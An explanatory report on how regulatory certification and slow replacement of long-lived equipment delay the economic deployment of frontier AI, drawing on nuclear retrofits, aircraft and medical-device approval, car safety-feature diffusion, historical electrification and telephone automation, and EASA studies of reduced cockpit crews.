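# Certification and capital replacement as brakes on the deployment of frontier AI

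## What are the two brakes, and which forecasts do they bear on?

A company can offer a new AI model to users on the day of release. The owner of the Limerick nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, whose first reactor entered service in 1986, got permission only in January 2026 to replace the plant's analogue safety controls with a single digital system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had never before approved so broad a digital change at an operating plant. Much of the American nuclear fleet still relies on analogue controls (NRC, 2026).

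Two brakes delay the general use of a working machine in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and medicine. The first is certification. Nobody may sell or operate a new system until a regulator has agreed that it is safe enough, and the time from a working system to that permission is the certification lag. The second is slow capital turnover. An aircraft or a reactor keeps earning money long after something better comes on the market, so owners replace equipment gradually, and a machine's service life (the number of years it stays in use) can run to decades. Certification delays a new system's first deployment, and slow capital turnover then delays its spread. Both brakes matter for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI of its time, to the extent that its economic value depends on its use in such machines.

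### Why the two delays add up

While an application is pending, owners keep buying the old kind of equipment, which stays in use for its full service life. They cannot start replacing the fleet with the new system until the certification lag is over.

A simple model shows the sum. Suppose that a fleet contains equal numbers of machines of every age, that owners replace each one only at the end of a service life of S years, and that every machine they buy after approval carries the new system. If the certification lag is L years, a share f of the fleet has the new system after

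L + f × S years,

counting from the day engineers first had it working. Take a lag of 7 years and a service life of 30, both invented for the example. Half the fleet has the system after 22 years and all of it after 37. Instant approval would bring the halfway point forward to year 15, which is a real gain but leaves most of the wait in place. For a product that needs no new equipment, S is close to zero and the lag is nearly the whole delay.

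In practice, owners can scrap machines early if the gain is large enough, so a very valuable AI system might shorten service lives by itself. They can also retrofit, adding a new system to equipment already in use. But a retrofit changes something that a regulator has already approved, so owners who retrofit to avoid slow turnover may have to go through the approval process. Installation also takes time. Limerick's digital control rooms will be installed during refuelling outages, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*.

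### What regulators approve

Three kinds of approval come up repeatedly in this subject: approval of a design, of a device for a stated use, and of a piece of equipment in a plant.

Type certification approves an aircraft design. EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes the process at the European Union's aviation regulator. The manufacturer presents the design once it is mature enough, and EASA judges it starting from the safety and environmental rules in force on the date of application. The manufacturer then proposes how to show compliance with each rule, including rules for any unusual feature, and needs EASA's agreement to the plan. In the next phase, which is the longest, the manufacturer produces the evidence through analysis, simulation, flight tests and ground tests such as simulated bird strikes. EASA sets a period of five years for a large aircraft and can extend it. The American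 regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), says that certifying a new type takes five to nine years. Once a design is certified, each aircraft built to it needs only a check that it conforms.

Premarket review is a regulator's assessment of a medical device before anyone may sell it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what the maker must submit, as FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* explains. Some low-risk devices need no submission. Makers of most moderate-risk devices file a "510(k)", which must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A device with no such equivalent can take the De Novo route if its risks are manageable. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, covers devices that sustain life, are implanted or could otherwise cause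 serious harm. It requires scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness.

The FDA judges a device for its intended use. A program cleared to measure a tumour on a scan is not cleared to diagnose one, even if the same software could do both. This is awkward for general-purpose AI, whose selling point is that nobody has to specify its uses in advance.

Qualifying safety equipment for a nuclear plant means producing and maintaining evidence that it will work when needed, in normal operation and in accidents, according to a draft safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2020). American inspectors look for a report concluding that the equipment can withstand conditions before, during and after the accidents the plant is designed for, without losing its safety function. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also expects the report to give a "qualified life" for the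 equipment.

Qualification supplies evidence but does not by itself authorize a change. A large change requires an amendment to the plant's operating licence, which can come before or after qualification. For example, NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) grants the amendment on condition that the owner finish seismic, environmental and electromagnetic testing of critical hardware before restarting each reactor with the new system.

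### Why a change can reopen an approval

An approval rests on evidence about one configuration. If the configuration changes, some of that evidence may no longer apply, so regulators need a rule for deciding which changes require another review.

In American aviation, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness, according to *Changes to Type Certificates* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Every other change is major, and the applicant has to show that the altered part and every area it affects comply with the rules, normally those in force on the date of the new application. The applicant can often use older rules if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, but a change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification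 no longer hold. Automation could easily meet that condition. For example, if the original certification assumed that a pilot would notice and correct a certain fault, that assumption no longer holds once software takes over the pilot's job. If a change is extensive enough, the aircraft legally counts as a new one, and the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires the manufacturer to apply for a new certificate.

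Under the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a change to medical software requires a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for better or worse. An update meant to improve clinical outcomes significantly will therefore probably need one, and the maker cannot sell the updated version until the FDA clears it. This makes the most valuable updates the most likely to be delayed. Many smaller changes need no new submission, provided the maker tests and documents them under its own quality system.

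Nuclear operators work under a similar split. They need a licence amendment before altering a plant if the alteration would change the technical specifications in the licence or meet any one of a list of criteria in the eCFR. Otherwise they may make the alteration on their own authority.

These rules suit equipment that stays the same for years. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a new version can behave differently in ways that nobody planned. If each replacement counts as a major change, a company must either keep an ageing model in its product or return to the regulator for every new one. How often companies face this choice depends on which updates regulators classify as major, so the classification matters nearly as much as the length of the first review.

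### Invention, product development and diffusion

Certification delays a technology between product development and first adoption, while slow capital replacement slows its diffusion. These stages come from "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation, or product development, turns those methods into something people and businesses can use. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use it, and diffusion is the wider process through which use increases.

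Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, even if progress in methods speeds up without limit. One reason they give is safety. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of the inputs in those tests was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly inferring the diagnosis from the treatment. Failures like this give regulators a reason to want evidence from real use, which is slow to collect.

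Much of their evidence, though, concerns delays that neither brake explains. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk and insurance, and found that most still run on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Replacing those methods wouldn't require replacing any long-lived machines. Electrification is a mixed case, because old capital and old habits both contributed to the delay. Factories saw little gain from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners rebuilt their layouts around production lines and reorganised the work. Slow diffusion in a heavily regulated industry therefore doesn't, by itself, prove that regulation caused it.

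Software also shows that a technology can be widely available before it is heavily used. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. By February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute such comparisons because a PC cost far more to buy and because counting users ignores how much each person uses the technology. The disagreement is mostly about whether to count users, who have multiplied very quickly, or the hours of work that AI takes over, which are what would show up in economic output.

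### Capability takeoff and economic takeoff

Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean a sudden acceleration, but not always of the same thing. A capability takeoff is a rapid rise in what the best AI systems can do. An economic takeoff is a rapid rise, caused by AI, in the growth rate of output.

Tom Davidson's definition, in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, is about capability. He asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. An AI system that could do these tasks counts even if nobody has permission to use it.

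In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic definition of slow takeoff. As quoted by the research group AI Impacts, it requires world output to double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, whereas an economy growing at 3% takes about 23 years to double. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier reserved "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, so two people who both predict a slow takeoff may be predicting very different worlds.

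The two kinds of takeoff can diverge even without regulation. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this by splitting the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. As an invented example, suppose AI starts at a thousandth of output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows at 3%. Total growth is about 4% in the second year, 7% in the third, 19% in the fourth and 58% in the fifth. In the sixth, the whole economy more than doubles. AI's contribution grew at the same rate throughout, but anyone watching only total output would have seen little sign of it for three years.

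Certification and capital turnover directly affect economic takeoff, because a machine adds to output only once someone is allowed to use it and has installed it. If they keep early AI out of the economy while capability keeps rising, however, they may prevent a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, which requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year. Their effect on capability takeoff is less direct and depends on whether AI research needs anything that regulators must approve or that takes decades to replace.

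Survey forecasts depend heavily on which target respondents are asked about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The paper describes full automation as requiring deployment as well as capability, but the 69-year gap is not a reliable measure of the delay the experts expect from the brakes. Differences in framing alone shifted answers by ten to fifteen years within a single definition, and both dates had moved a long way since the previous survey, with the date for full automation moving by 48 years.

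AI has also become more capable since then. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Leading systems had also reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and models released since February are more capable still. Performance is still uneven, and regulators care more about rare failures than average success. But for a growing share of tasks, it is no longer clear that lack of ability is the main limit on AI's use. If AI can do the work, how long can the need for approval and the slow replacement of old equipment delay its use? How much of the economy can it reach without waiting for either?

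## How long does it take to replace the equipment an economy runs on?

The model of certification lag, L, and service life, S, also gives the share of a fleet that has a new system at any given date. If t is the number of years since engineers first had the system working, the share is

f = (t − L) / S,

with f at zero until approval and at 100% once the fraction reaches 1.

Suppose certification takes 7 years and an aircraft serves for 25. Ten years after the system first worked, airlines have been able to buy it for only three years and have replaced 3/25 of the fleet, or 12%. The share reaches 52% after 20 years and 100% after 32. Each year cut from certification adds four percentage points to the share while replacement is under way, so cutting certification to two years would raise the share in year 20 to 72%.

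The formula assumes that every machine sold after approval carries the new system. Manufacturers more often introduce a system on expensive models, or as an option, and extend it to the rest over several years. If only 40% of new aircraft ever carried it, the fleet's share would be 21% in year 20 and would never pass 40%. Suppose instead that the share of new aircraft with the system rises steadily from zero to 100% over R years. After those R years, and until the earliest equipped aircraft retire, the fleet's share is

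f = (t − L − R/2) / S.

If R is ten years, less than 2% of the fleet has the system in year 10 and 32% has it in year 20. The halfway point moves from year 19.5 to year 24.5. Full replacement moves from year 32 to year 42, because airlines are still buying a few old-style aircraft in year 17 and keep them for 25 years. A slow start in sales therefore delays the halfway point by half the length of the slow start, and full replacement by all of it.

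### How new features spread through American cars

Cars are the best-measured case. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and don't wait for a regulator to approve each design. L is therefore small for an ordinary safety feature, and nearly all of the delay comes from sales and turnover.

The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by American car insurers, forecasts when safety features will reach most vehicles on the road. For *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), the institute recorded whether each feature was standard, optional or unavailable on every model in every model year, and matched those records to counts of registered vehicles. It used vehicle identification numbers from 13 manufacturers to estimate how many buyers had paid for optional features. For the forecast, it assumed that sales of new vehicles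 would grow by 0.7% a year and that vehicles would leave the road at the average rate for their age over the past 30 years, with a small allowance for increasing durability. It then fitted a statistical curve to the past data and extended it.

| Feature | First model year | Compulsory on new vehicles | Share of registered vehicles, 2023 | Expected to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | from 2011 | 80% | 2034 |
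| Rear camera | 2002 | from 2018 | 57% | 2040 |
| Front automatic emergency braking | 2006 | not by 2023 | 28% | 2045 |
| Adaptive cruise control with lane centring | 2014 | not by 2023 | 5% | after 2050 |

The figures for stability control, which helps to prevent skids, count every vehicle on which the feature was standard or optional. The other rows are estimates of how many vehicles actually have the feature. In 2023, for example, automatic braking was available on 36% of vehicles, but only 28% had it.

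Stability control, rear cameras and automatic braking each take 38 or 39 years to get from the first model year to 95% of vehicles, much longer than most cars last. Much of the extra time comes from slow sales at the start. Nine years after its introduction, for example, stability control was standard on only 23% of new models and optional on another 14%.

Rear cameras allow a cleaner test of the formula because almost every new vehicle now has one. Between 2021 and 2023, the share of vehicles with a camera rose from 49% to 57%, or four percentage points a year. That is the rate the formula predicts for a service life of 25 years. At that pace, cameras would reach 95% of vehicles in about 2033. The institute forecasts 2040 because it expects growth to stay close to four points a year until 2028 and then average less than two.

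Part of this slowdown is real, because vehicles retire at different ages rather than at the single age the formula assumes. Some crash within a few years, so a new car with a camera often replaces another car with a camera, while a minority of vehicles stay on the road for decades. But part of it comes from the choice of statistical curve, which can only approach 100% gradually. The institute acknowledges that no feature has reached 100%, so nobody has observed how the last few per cent of vehicles without one disappear. The midpoints are therefore more trustworthy than the 95% dates. They also matter more for economic output, since owners tend to use their oldest machines least.

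A mandate does little to speed this up. It applies to new vehicles, so it can shorten R but not S. Stability control became compulsory on new light vehicles in September 2011, yet by 2014 it was available on only 47% of registered vehicles, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's 2015 bulletin. The bulletin also estimated that making other features compulsory from the 2016 model year would speed up their spread by six years at most. Front crash prevention, which includes systems that only warn the driver, would have reached 95% of vehicles in 2039 instead of 2045.

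An industry agreement can also speed up adoption. Twenty carmakers promised to fit automatic braking to nearly all new vehicles by the production year that began in September 2022, and it was standard on 78% of models for the 2023 model year. The institute expects the share of vehicles with automatic braking to rise from 28% in 2023 to 51% in 2028, partly because of this agreement.

### How good the forecasts have been

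The Highway Loss Data Institute's short-range forecasts have held up well. Automotive Fleet reported an early forecast that stability control would reach half of all vehicles in 2015, 20 years after its introduction. The share recorded in 2014 was 47%, almost exactly on course. In 2022 the institute forecast that automatic braking would go from 18% of vehicles in 2021 to 43% in 2026, and its later estimate of 28% for 2023 lies on a straight line between the two. In its May 2025 update, whose figures the National Safety Council reproduces, the institute forecasts that 55% of vehicles will have automatic braking in 2029 and 78% will have rear cameras. Both figures continue the trend in the previous year's forecast. The 2029 forecast is only 24% for adaptive cruise control with lane centring, the listed feature closest to automated driving.

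The long-range dates have been less stable and have mostly moved later. The early forecast was that stability control would take 34 years to reach 95%, which means 2029. The 2015 bulletin put the date at 2032 and the 2022 bulletin put it at 2035, but it has since moved to 2034. The institute's date for rear cameras was 2039 in a forecast that F&I Magazine reported in 2018, and has since moved to 2040. The date for automatic braking was 2045 in both 2022 and 2024.

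One likely reason for the slippage is that in 2015 the forecasters assumed new-car sales would grow by 2% a year, almost three times the rate they assume now. Another is that Americans now keep their vehicles longer. The Korean newspaper Herald Economy (2026) reported that the average age of cars and light trucks on American roads rose from 10.4 years in 2008 to 13 in early 2026. Even a forecast based on decades of registration data can therefore miss by five years, because S changes.

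### How long different machines last

The most commonly published figure is average age, not service life. In the formula's evenly aged fleet, the average machine is halfway through its life, so an average age of 13 years implies a service life of 26. Sales imply a shorter service life. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) counts 289 million vehicles in use and just over 16 million new registrations in 2024. At that rate, buying as many vehicles as are now in use would take 18 years. The two estimates differ because sales vary from year to year and because some vehicles last far longer than others, which raises the average age. The observed spread of rear cameras fits the 26-year estimate better.

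The average age of cars also varies by country. The average Chinese car is under seven years old, according to Carscoops' *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old* (2026). A fleet can be young because owners scrap cars early or because it has grown quickly. In both cases, recent purchases make up a larger share of the fleet, so a feature that appears only on new cars spreads faster.

In rounded planning figures, airliners typically serve for about 25 years, hospital scanners for about ten, and servers in data centres for five or six. The NRC licenses a new reactor for up to 40 years and can then extend the licence by up to 20 years at a time, so a plant may run for 60 years or more. If owners replaced whole machines and every new one carried the latest system, half of all servers would have it within three years of approval, half of scanners within five and half of airliners within about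 12. Reaching half of all reactors would take 30 years, which helps to explain why Limerick's owner is replacing the controls and keeping the reactors.

The computers that train and run AI are replaced much more often than most of the machines that AI might operate. An airline that buys an aircraft today, for example, will probably still be flying it after data centres have replaced their servers four times.

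### Why owners keep old machines

The purchase price of an old machine is a sunk cost, and the owner can recover only what the machine would sell for. An owner deciding whether to replace it should compare the cost of keeping it for another year with the full yearly cost of a new one. Keeping the old machine costs its fuel, labour and repairs, plus the resale value it loses during the year. The yearly cost of a new machine includes its running costs, its purchase price spread over its life, and interest on the money.

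Suppose an old machine costs $100,000 a year to keep, and a new one costs $60,000 a year to run and $50,000 a year to own. The new machine is 40% cheaper to run, but its full cost is $110,000, so the owner keeps the old one. A firm that needs an additional machine has to pay to own one whichever type it chooses, so it buys the new type. A technology can therefore take over new sales within a few years while most machines in use remain old.

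AI could speed up replacement by making the new machine cheaper to run. If AI cut its running cost to $40,000, its full cost would be $90,000 and the owner would replace the old machine at once. Savings that large are plausible where most of the running cost is an operator's wages and AI can do the operator's job, but much less plausible where most of it is fuel or where the law still requires a person to be present.

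American car owners have recently behaved much as this comparison predicts. Herald Economy attributes the ageing of the fleet mainly to higher prices for new cars and higher interest on car loans. Better durability also contributes by keeping repair costs down. The average new car was on sale for $52,635 at the beginning of December 2026, according to *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity* (Kirchner, 2026). Owners become more likely to scrap a very old car when it needs an expensive repair.

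A manufacturer has to recover the cost of approval through the price of the machine, and a higher price gives owners another reason to keep what they have. A slow, costly approval process can therefore lengthen both the certification lag and the service life of existing equipment.

### When it pays to wait

Fast technical progress can make firms delay buying new equipment. A firm that expects a much better model soon has a reason not to buy the current one, even if the current one would already pay for itself. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg made this argument in his 1976 essay *On technological expectations*. He thought that economists had neglected these expectations when explaining how quickly firms adopt better technology.

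Suppose a machine lasts 20 years and today's model would save its owner $10,000 a year, while next year's model will cost the same and save $12,000. Waiting a year costs the owner $10,000 in savings but gains $2,000 in each of the other 19 years, or $38,000. Ignoring interest, the owner should wait. If the machine lasted only three years, waiting would gain just $4,000, and the owner should buy now.

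Waiting a year to buy a machine that lasts 20 years is worthwhile if the next model is more than about 5% better, but for a machine that lasts three years, the next model has to be 50% better. Progress therefore delays purchases most in industries whose equipment lasts longest, where turnover is already slow. Rapid improvement in AI could lead an airline or a hospital to put off buying a machine with AI built in, and the case for delay gets stronger the more improvement it expects.

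Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, modelled the adoption decisions of firms that expect the best current technology to improve, and tested the predictions against data. The results supported Rosenberg, but they do not establish how large the effect would be for AI, and several things could weaken it. A firm that is losing customers to a competitor with better machines may not be able to wait. A firm can also lease equipment, which leaves the risk of obsolescence with the leasing company. Above all, the example assumes that buying today's machine means keeping today's performance. If the maker can later install a better AI model on the same hardware, the buyer loses little by buying now, although in a regulated machine that update may itself need approval.

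### Factories and telephone exchanges

Long equipment lives and hesitant buyers don't explain all slow adoption. In two well-studied cases from American history, a new technology took decades to spread even though no safety regulator had to approve it.

The economic historian Paul David studied the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand close to the engine, and many factories had several storeys to keep the shafts short. When owners first bought electric motors, they often used one to turn the existing shafts and left everything else in place. This saved some fuel but changed little about how people worked. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of production,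 in lighter single-storey buildings, and could stop one machine without stopping the rest.

In 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose quickly over the next decade. The economic historian Paul David attributed much of the delay to the durability of the old plants. Tearing down a serviceable factory built around steam was unprofitable, so layouts suited to electric motors came mainly with new buildings.

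In this case, the delay caused by long-lived equipment is hard to separate from the delay caused by reorganisation. Owners could not get the full benefit of electrification without redesigning their factories, and they had little reason to redesign them while the old buildings were still useful. Shorter-lived buildings would have sped up electrification, but somebody would still have had to work out how to design an electric factory.

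Telephone switching is a better case for isolating the effect of reorganisation. Inventors developed mechanical switching, which connects calls without a human operator, in the 1880s. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, began replacing its operators only in the late 1910s and did not finish until the 1970s. The potential saving was obvious, because AT&T was the largest firm in the United States for most of the twentieth century and operators had once made up more than half of its workforce. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) examines why the replacement took so long.

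AT&T had few of the usual reasons to automate slowly. It had access to capital and a powerful central management, and it manufactured its own equipment. But Feigenbaum and Gross describe its operators as central to a production system that had developed around them, with links to nearly every other activity in the business. Automation began only after AT&T had adapted the technology and the company to each other.

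Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switching in more than half of the American telephone network, according to Feigenbaum and Gross in *Answering the Call of Automation*. That was quick for such a large system, but the rest took about three more decades, largely for economic reasons. Automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, so it reached smaller places when the equipment improved or their service areas grew. The age of the old switchboards plays little part in this explanation.

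The AT&T case is evidence against expecting AI to take over a job as soon as it can perform the job's main task. Machines could connect calls, a narrow and repetitive task, about 30 years before AT&T started to use them widely. One potentially important difference is that a mechanical switch could not take on the operators' other duties, whereas a general-purpose frontier AI system might handle many of them, which would leave the company less to redesign.

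The delay that reorganisation adds depends on when it happens. A firm loses no extra time if it redesigns its work while a regulator is still reviewing the machine, but if it has to use the machine before it can learn how to reorganise, the years of learning add to the certification lag. In this second case, faster approval would also let the learning start sooner. Electrification was an example of the second case, as factory owners spent decades running electric motors in buildings designed for steam before new layouts became common.

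## How has aircraft certification slowed automation in the cockpit?

Unlike factory owners and AT&T, aircraft makers need a safety regulator's permission to automate, but they have still automated much of flying. In the 1950s a long-haul airliner could have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios, navigation computers and engine monitoring made the last three unnecessary, and the Boeing 767, which entered service in 1982, needed only the two pilots. Airliners have also been landing themselves in fog since the 1960s, with the pilots setting up and supervising the approach. But more than 40 years after the 767, airliners must still have at least two pilots, so the second pilot's job is a good place to look for the effect of certification.

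### From application to certificate

Airbus launched the A321XLR, a long-range version of an existing single-aisle airliner, in June 2019, and it has since gone through every stage of approval. Its certification basis combined the existing rules with "special conditions" for features that those rules did not cover. The XLR has a fuel tank built into the rear fuselage, beneath the passengers, so EASA wrote a special condition about protecting them from a fire under the aircraft after a crash.

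Airbus and EASA also had to agree on the means of compliance, or how to prove that the design met each rule. Airbus flew the first of three test aircraft in June 2022, and EASA issued the certificate in July 2024, five years after the launch. Airbus had hoped to deliver the first XLR in 2023, but extra protection around the tank contributed to a delay.

Larger projects can take much longer. When Boeing's 777-9 first flew in January 2020, the company expected to deliver the first one in 2021. In October 2025 Boeing postponed that delivery to 2027. Problems with the engines and the structure caused some of the delay, as did closer scrutiny by the FAA.

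Changing a certified design repeats these stages on a smaller scale, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep old cockpits. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to a certificate it first issued in 1967. The MAX still lacks the central warning display that Boeing introduced on the 767. Adding one would have meant more certification work and more training for pilots who already flew the 737.

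The MAX is also the best-known case of automation whose approval depended on an assumption about pilots. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation within seconds. In 2018 and 2019 two crews could not regain control after false activations, and 346 people died. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

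### How regulators approve flight software

Approval of any aircraft system starts from the worst thing that its failure could do. If a failure could destroy the aircraft, it must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as less than about once per billion flight hours. The number comes from the accident record of earlier airliners. They had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures of aircraft systems. Regulators assumed that a new design might have 100 different ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance among them:

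1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour.

The target therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure and not to the aircraft as a whole.

Software doesn't wear out, so engineers can't estimate its failure rate as they would for a pump. Instead, they control how carefully people write and check it. Manufacturers normally follow DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the American body RTCA and issued in Europe by EUROCAE as ED-12C. The more severe the possible failure, the higher the software's assurance level and the more objectives the developer must meet.

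| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target rate on an airliner | Objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 per billion hours | 71 | Every condition in every decision |
| B | Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries, or an overloaded crew | 1 per 10 million hours | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
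| C | Major: much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew | 1 per 100,000 hours | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 per 1,000 hours (a guide only) | 26 | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 | No set amount |

At the higher levels, the core of the method is a chain of documents. Engineers break each system requirement into detailed software requirements, then write code to meet them. A reviewer must be able to trace any requirement to the code that implements it, and any piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it. Engineers also derive tests from the requirements, then measure which code the tests exercised, because code that no test reached may do something that no requirement calls for.

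Level A is the most demanding level of flight software certification. Suppose the software acts only if condition X is true and either Y or Z is true. The tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. That takes at least four tests for this one decision, and flight software contains thousands of decisions.

### Why a neural network fits badly

A neural network that finds the runway in a camera image has no such chain. Engineers can write the top-level requirement, for example that the network must detect a runway from three miles away in daylight. They then collect labelled images, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's answers are nearly always right. The code that runs the network is short and consists mostly of multiplication and addition. The network's behaviour comes from the weights, and nobody can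 say which requirement a particular weight implements.

Measuring which code the tests exercised doesn't help either. The network performs nearly the same calculation on every image, so a single image may exercise every line of code without showing engineers how the network handles the next one. Testing alone also can't establish a rate of one failure per billion hours. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, says the underlying conflict is that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design.

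Regulators are developing "learning assurance" to fill the gap. Developers would have to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the network on new or distorted inputs. But according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA has set objectives of this kind without regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. A developer can therefore do the work without knowing whether the regulator will accept it. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) also describes uncertainty about how to certify learned systems confidently.

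Cockpit systems already make limited use of machine learning. The FAA cites ACAS X, a collision-avoidance standard whose designers used machine learning to develop weighted risk models in place of hand-built scenarios. The resulting logic is fixed before flight. The FAA calls this "learned" AI and distinguishes it from "learning" AI, which would keep adapting in service and would need a different method of approval.

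### One pilot in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed two reductions in crew to EASA. Under extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. This proposal aims to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, which now carry a third or fourth so that crew members can take turns to rest. Under single-pilot operations, one pilot would be alone in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

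EASA commissioned a study, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, of whether either arrangement would be as safe as two pilots, which is a demanding standard. For the cruise proposal, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, started from a description of how two pilots handle about 25 situations, such as an engine failure, a fuel leak or a sick passenger, and asked what would change in each if one pilot were asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots and two sets of simulator experiments, one in an Airbus A320 simulator on sleep and boredom and the other in an A350 simulator on normal flight and failures.

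Some results favoured the proposal. Pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable or lower, and crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a period of solo flying. However, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, which weakens the second result. The experiment also had few participants.

Other results were worse. Four fifths of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. One pilot, dealing alone with a medical emergency in the cabin, chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Crews also found it hard to work together again after an interrupted rest.

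Rutten and colleagues found several hazards that better piloting would not remove:

- A pilot can remain impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking, but may have to help in an emergency at once. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time.
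- In an old simulation study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. No available sensor can match a colleague at noticing the whole range of symptoms, and pilots are unlikely to accept devices attached to the body. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes or so, but a cargo flight may have no cabin crew.
- The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for two to two and a half hours, while healthy pilots go a little more than two hours on average between toilet breaks.
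- No existing technology or procedure replaces the second pilot's checks on the first pilot's decisions.

In June 2025 the researchers concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a narrower claim than saying the proposal is unsafe. Manufacturers had not given them details of the systems they planned to add, so the researchers repeatedly had to leave the effect of those systems out of their estimates. EASA worded the finding with similar care, referring to "the current cockpit design".

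Approval might not have saved airlines much money at first. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit because they assumed that the limits on pilots' duty hours would stay the same. In that case, airlines would have needed those limits changed too before they could profit from the approval.

### One pilot throughout

Pilots already routinely fly small aircraft alone, and several small business jets, including the HondaJet and the Pilatus PC-24, are approved for a single pilot. But *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) explains that regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because fewer people would die in a crash. A large airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers.

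Flights with a single pilot have a poor safety record when that pilot falls ill. American accident data for 1980 to 1989 include 32 cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and similar commercial flights, in which 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases in the same period, and the other pilot landed safely every time.

Medical standards for airline pilots already rely on the second pilot. The "1% rule", which helps to set those standards, allows a pilot up to a 1% chance of becoming incapacitated in a year, or about one in a million per hour. Sudden incapacitation is immediately dangerous only near the ground, which accounts for about a tenth of a short flight, and the rule assumes that the second pilot fails to take over in one such case in 100. Multiplying the hourly risk by these two fractions gives one fatal accident per billion hours, the same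 as the target for a catastrophic system failure.

With only one pilot, incapacitation during the cruise also matters, because someone or something else has to land the aircraft. To keep the risk at one in a billion, automation would have to notice the problem, take control, choose an airport and land safely in all but one case in 1,000.

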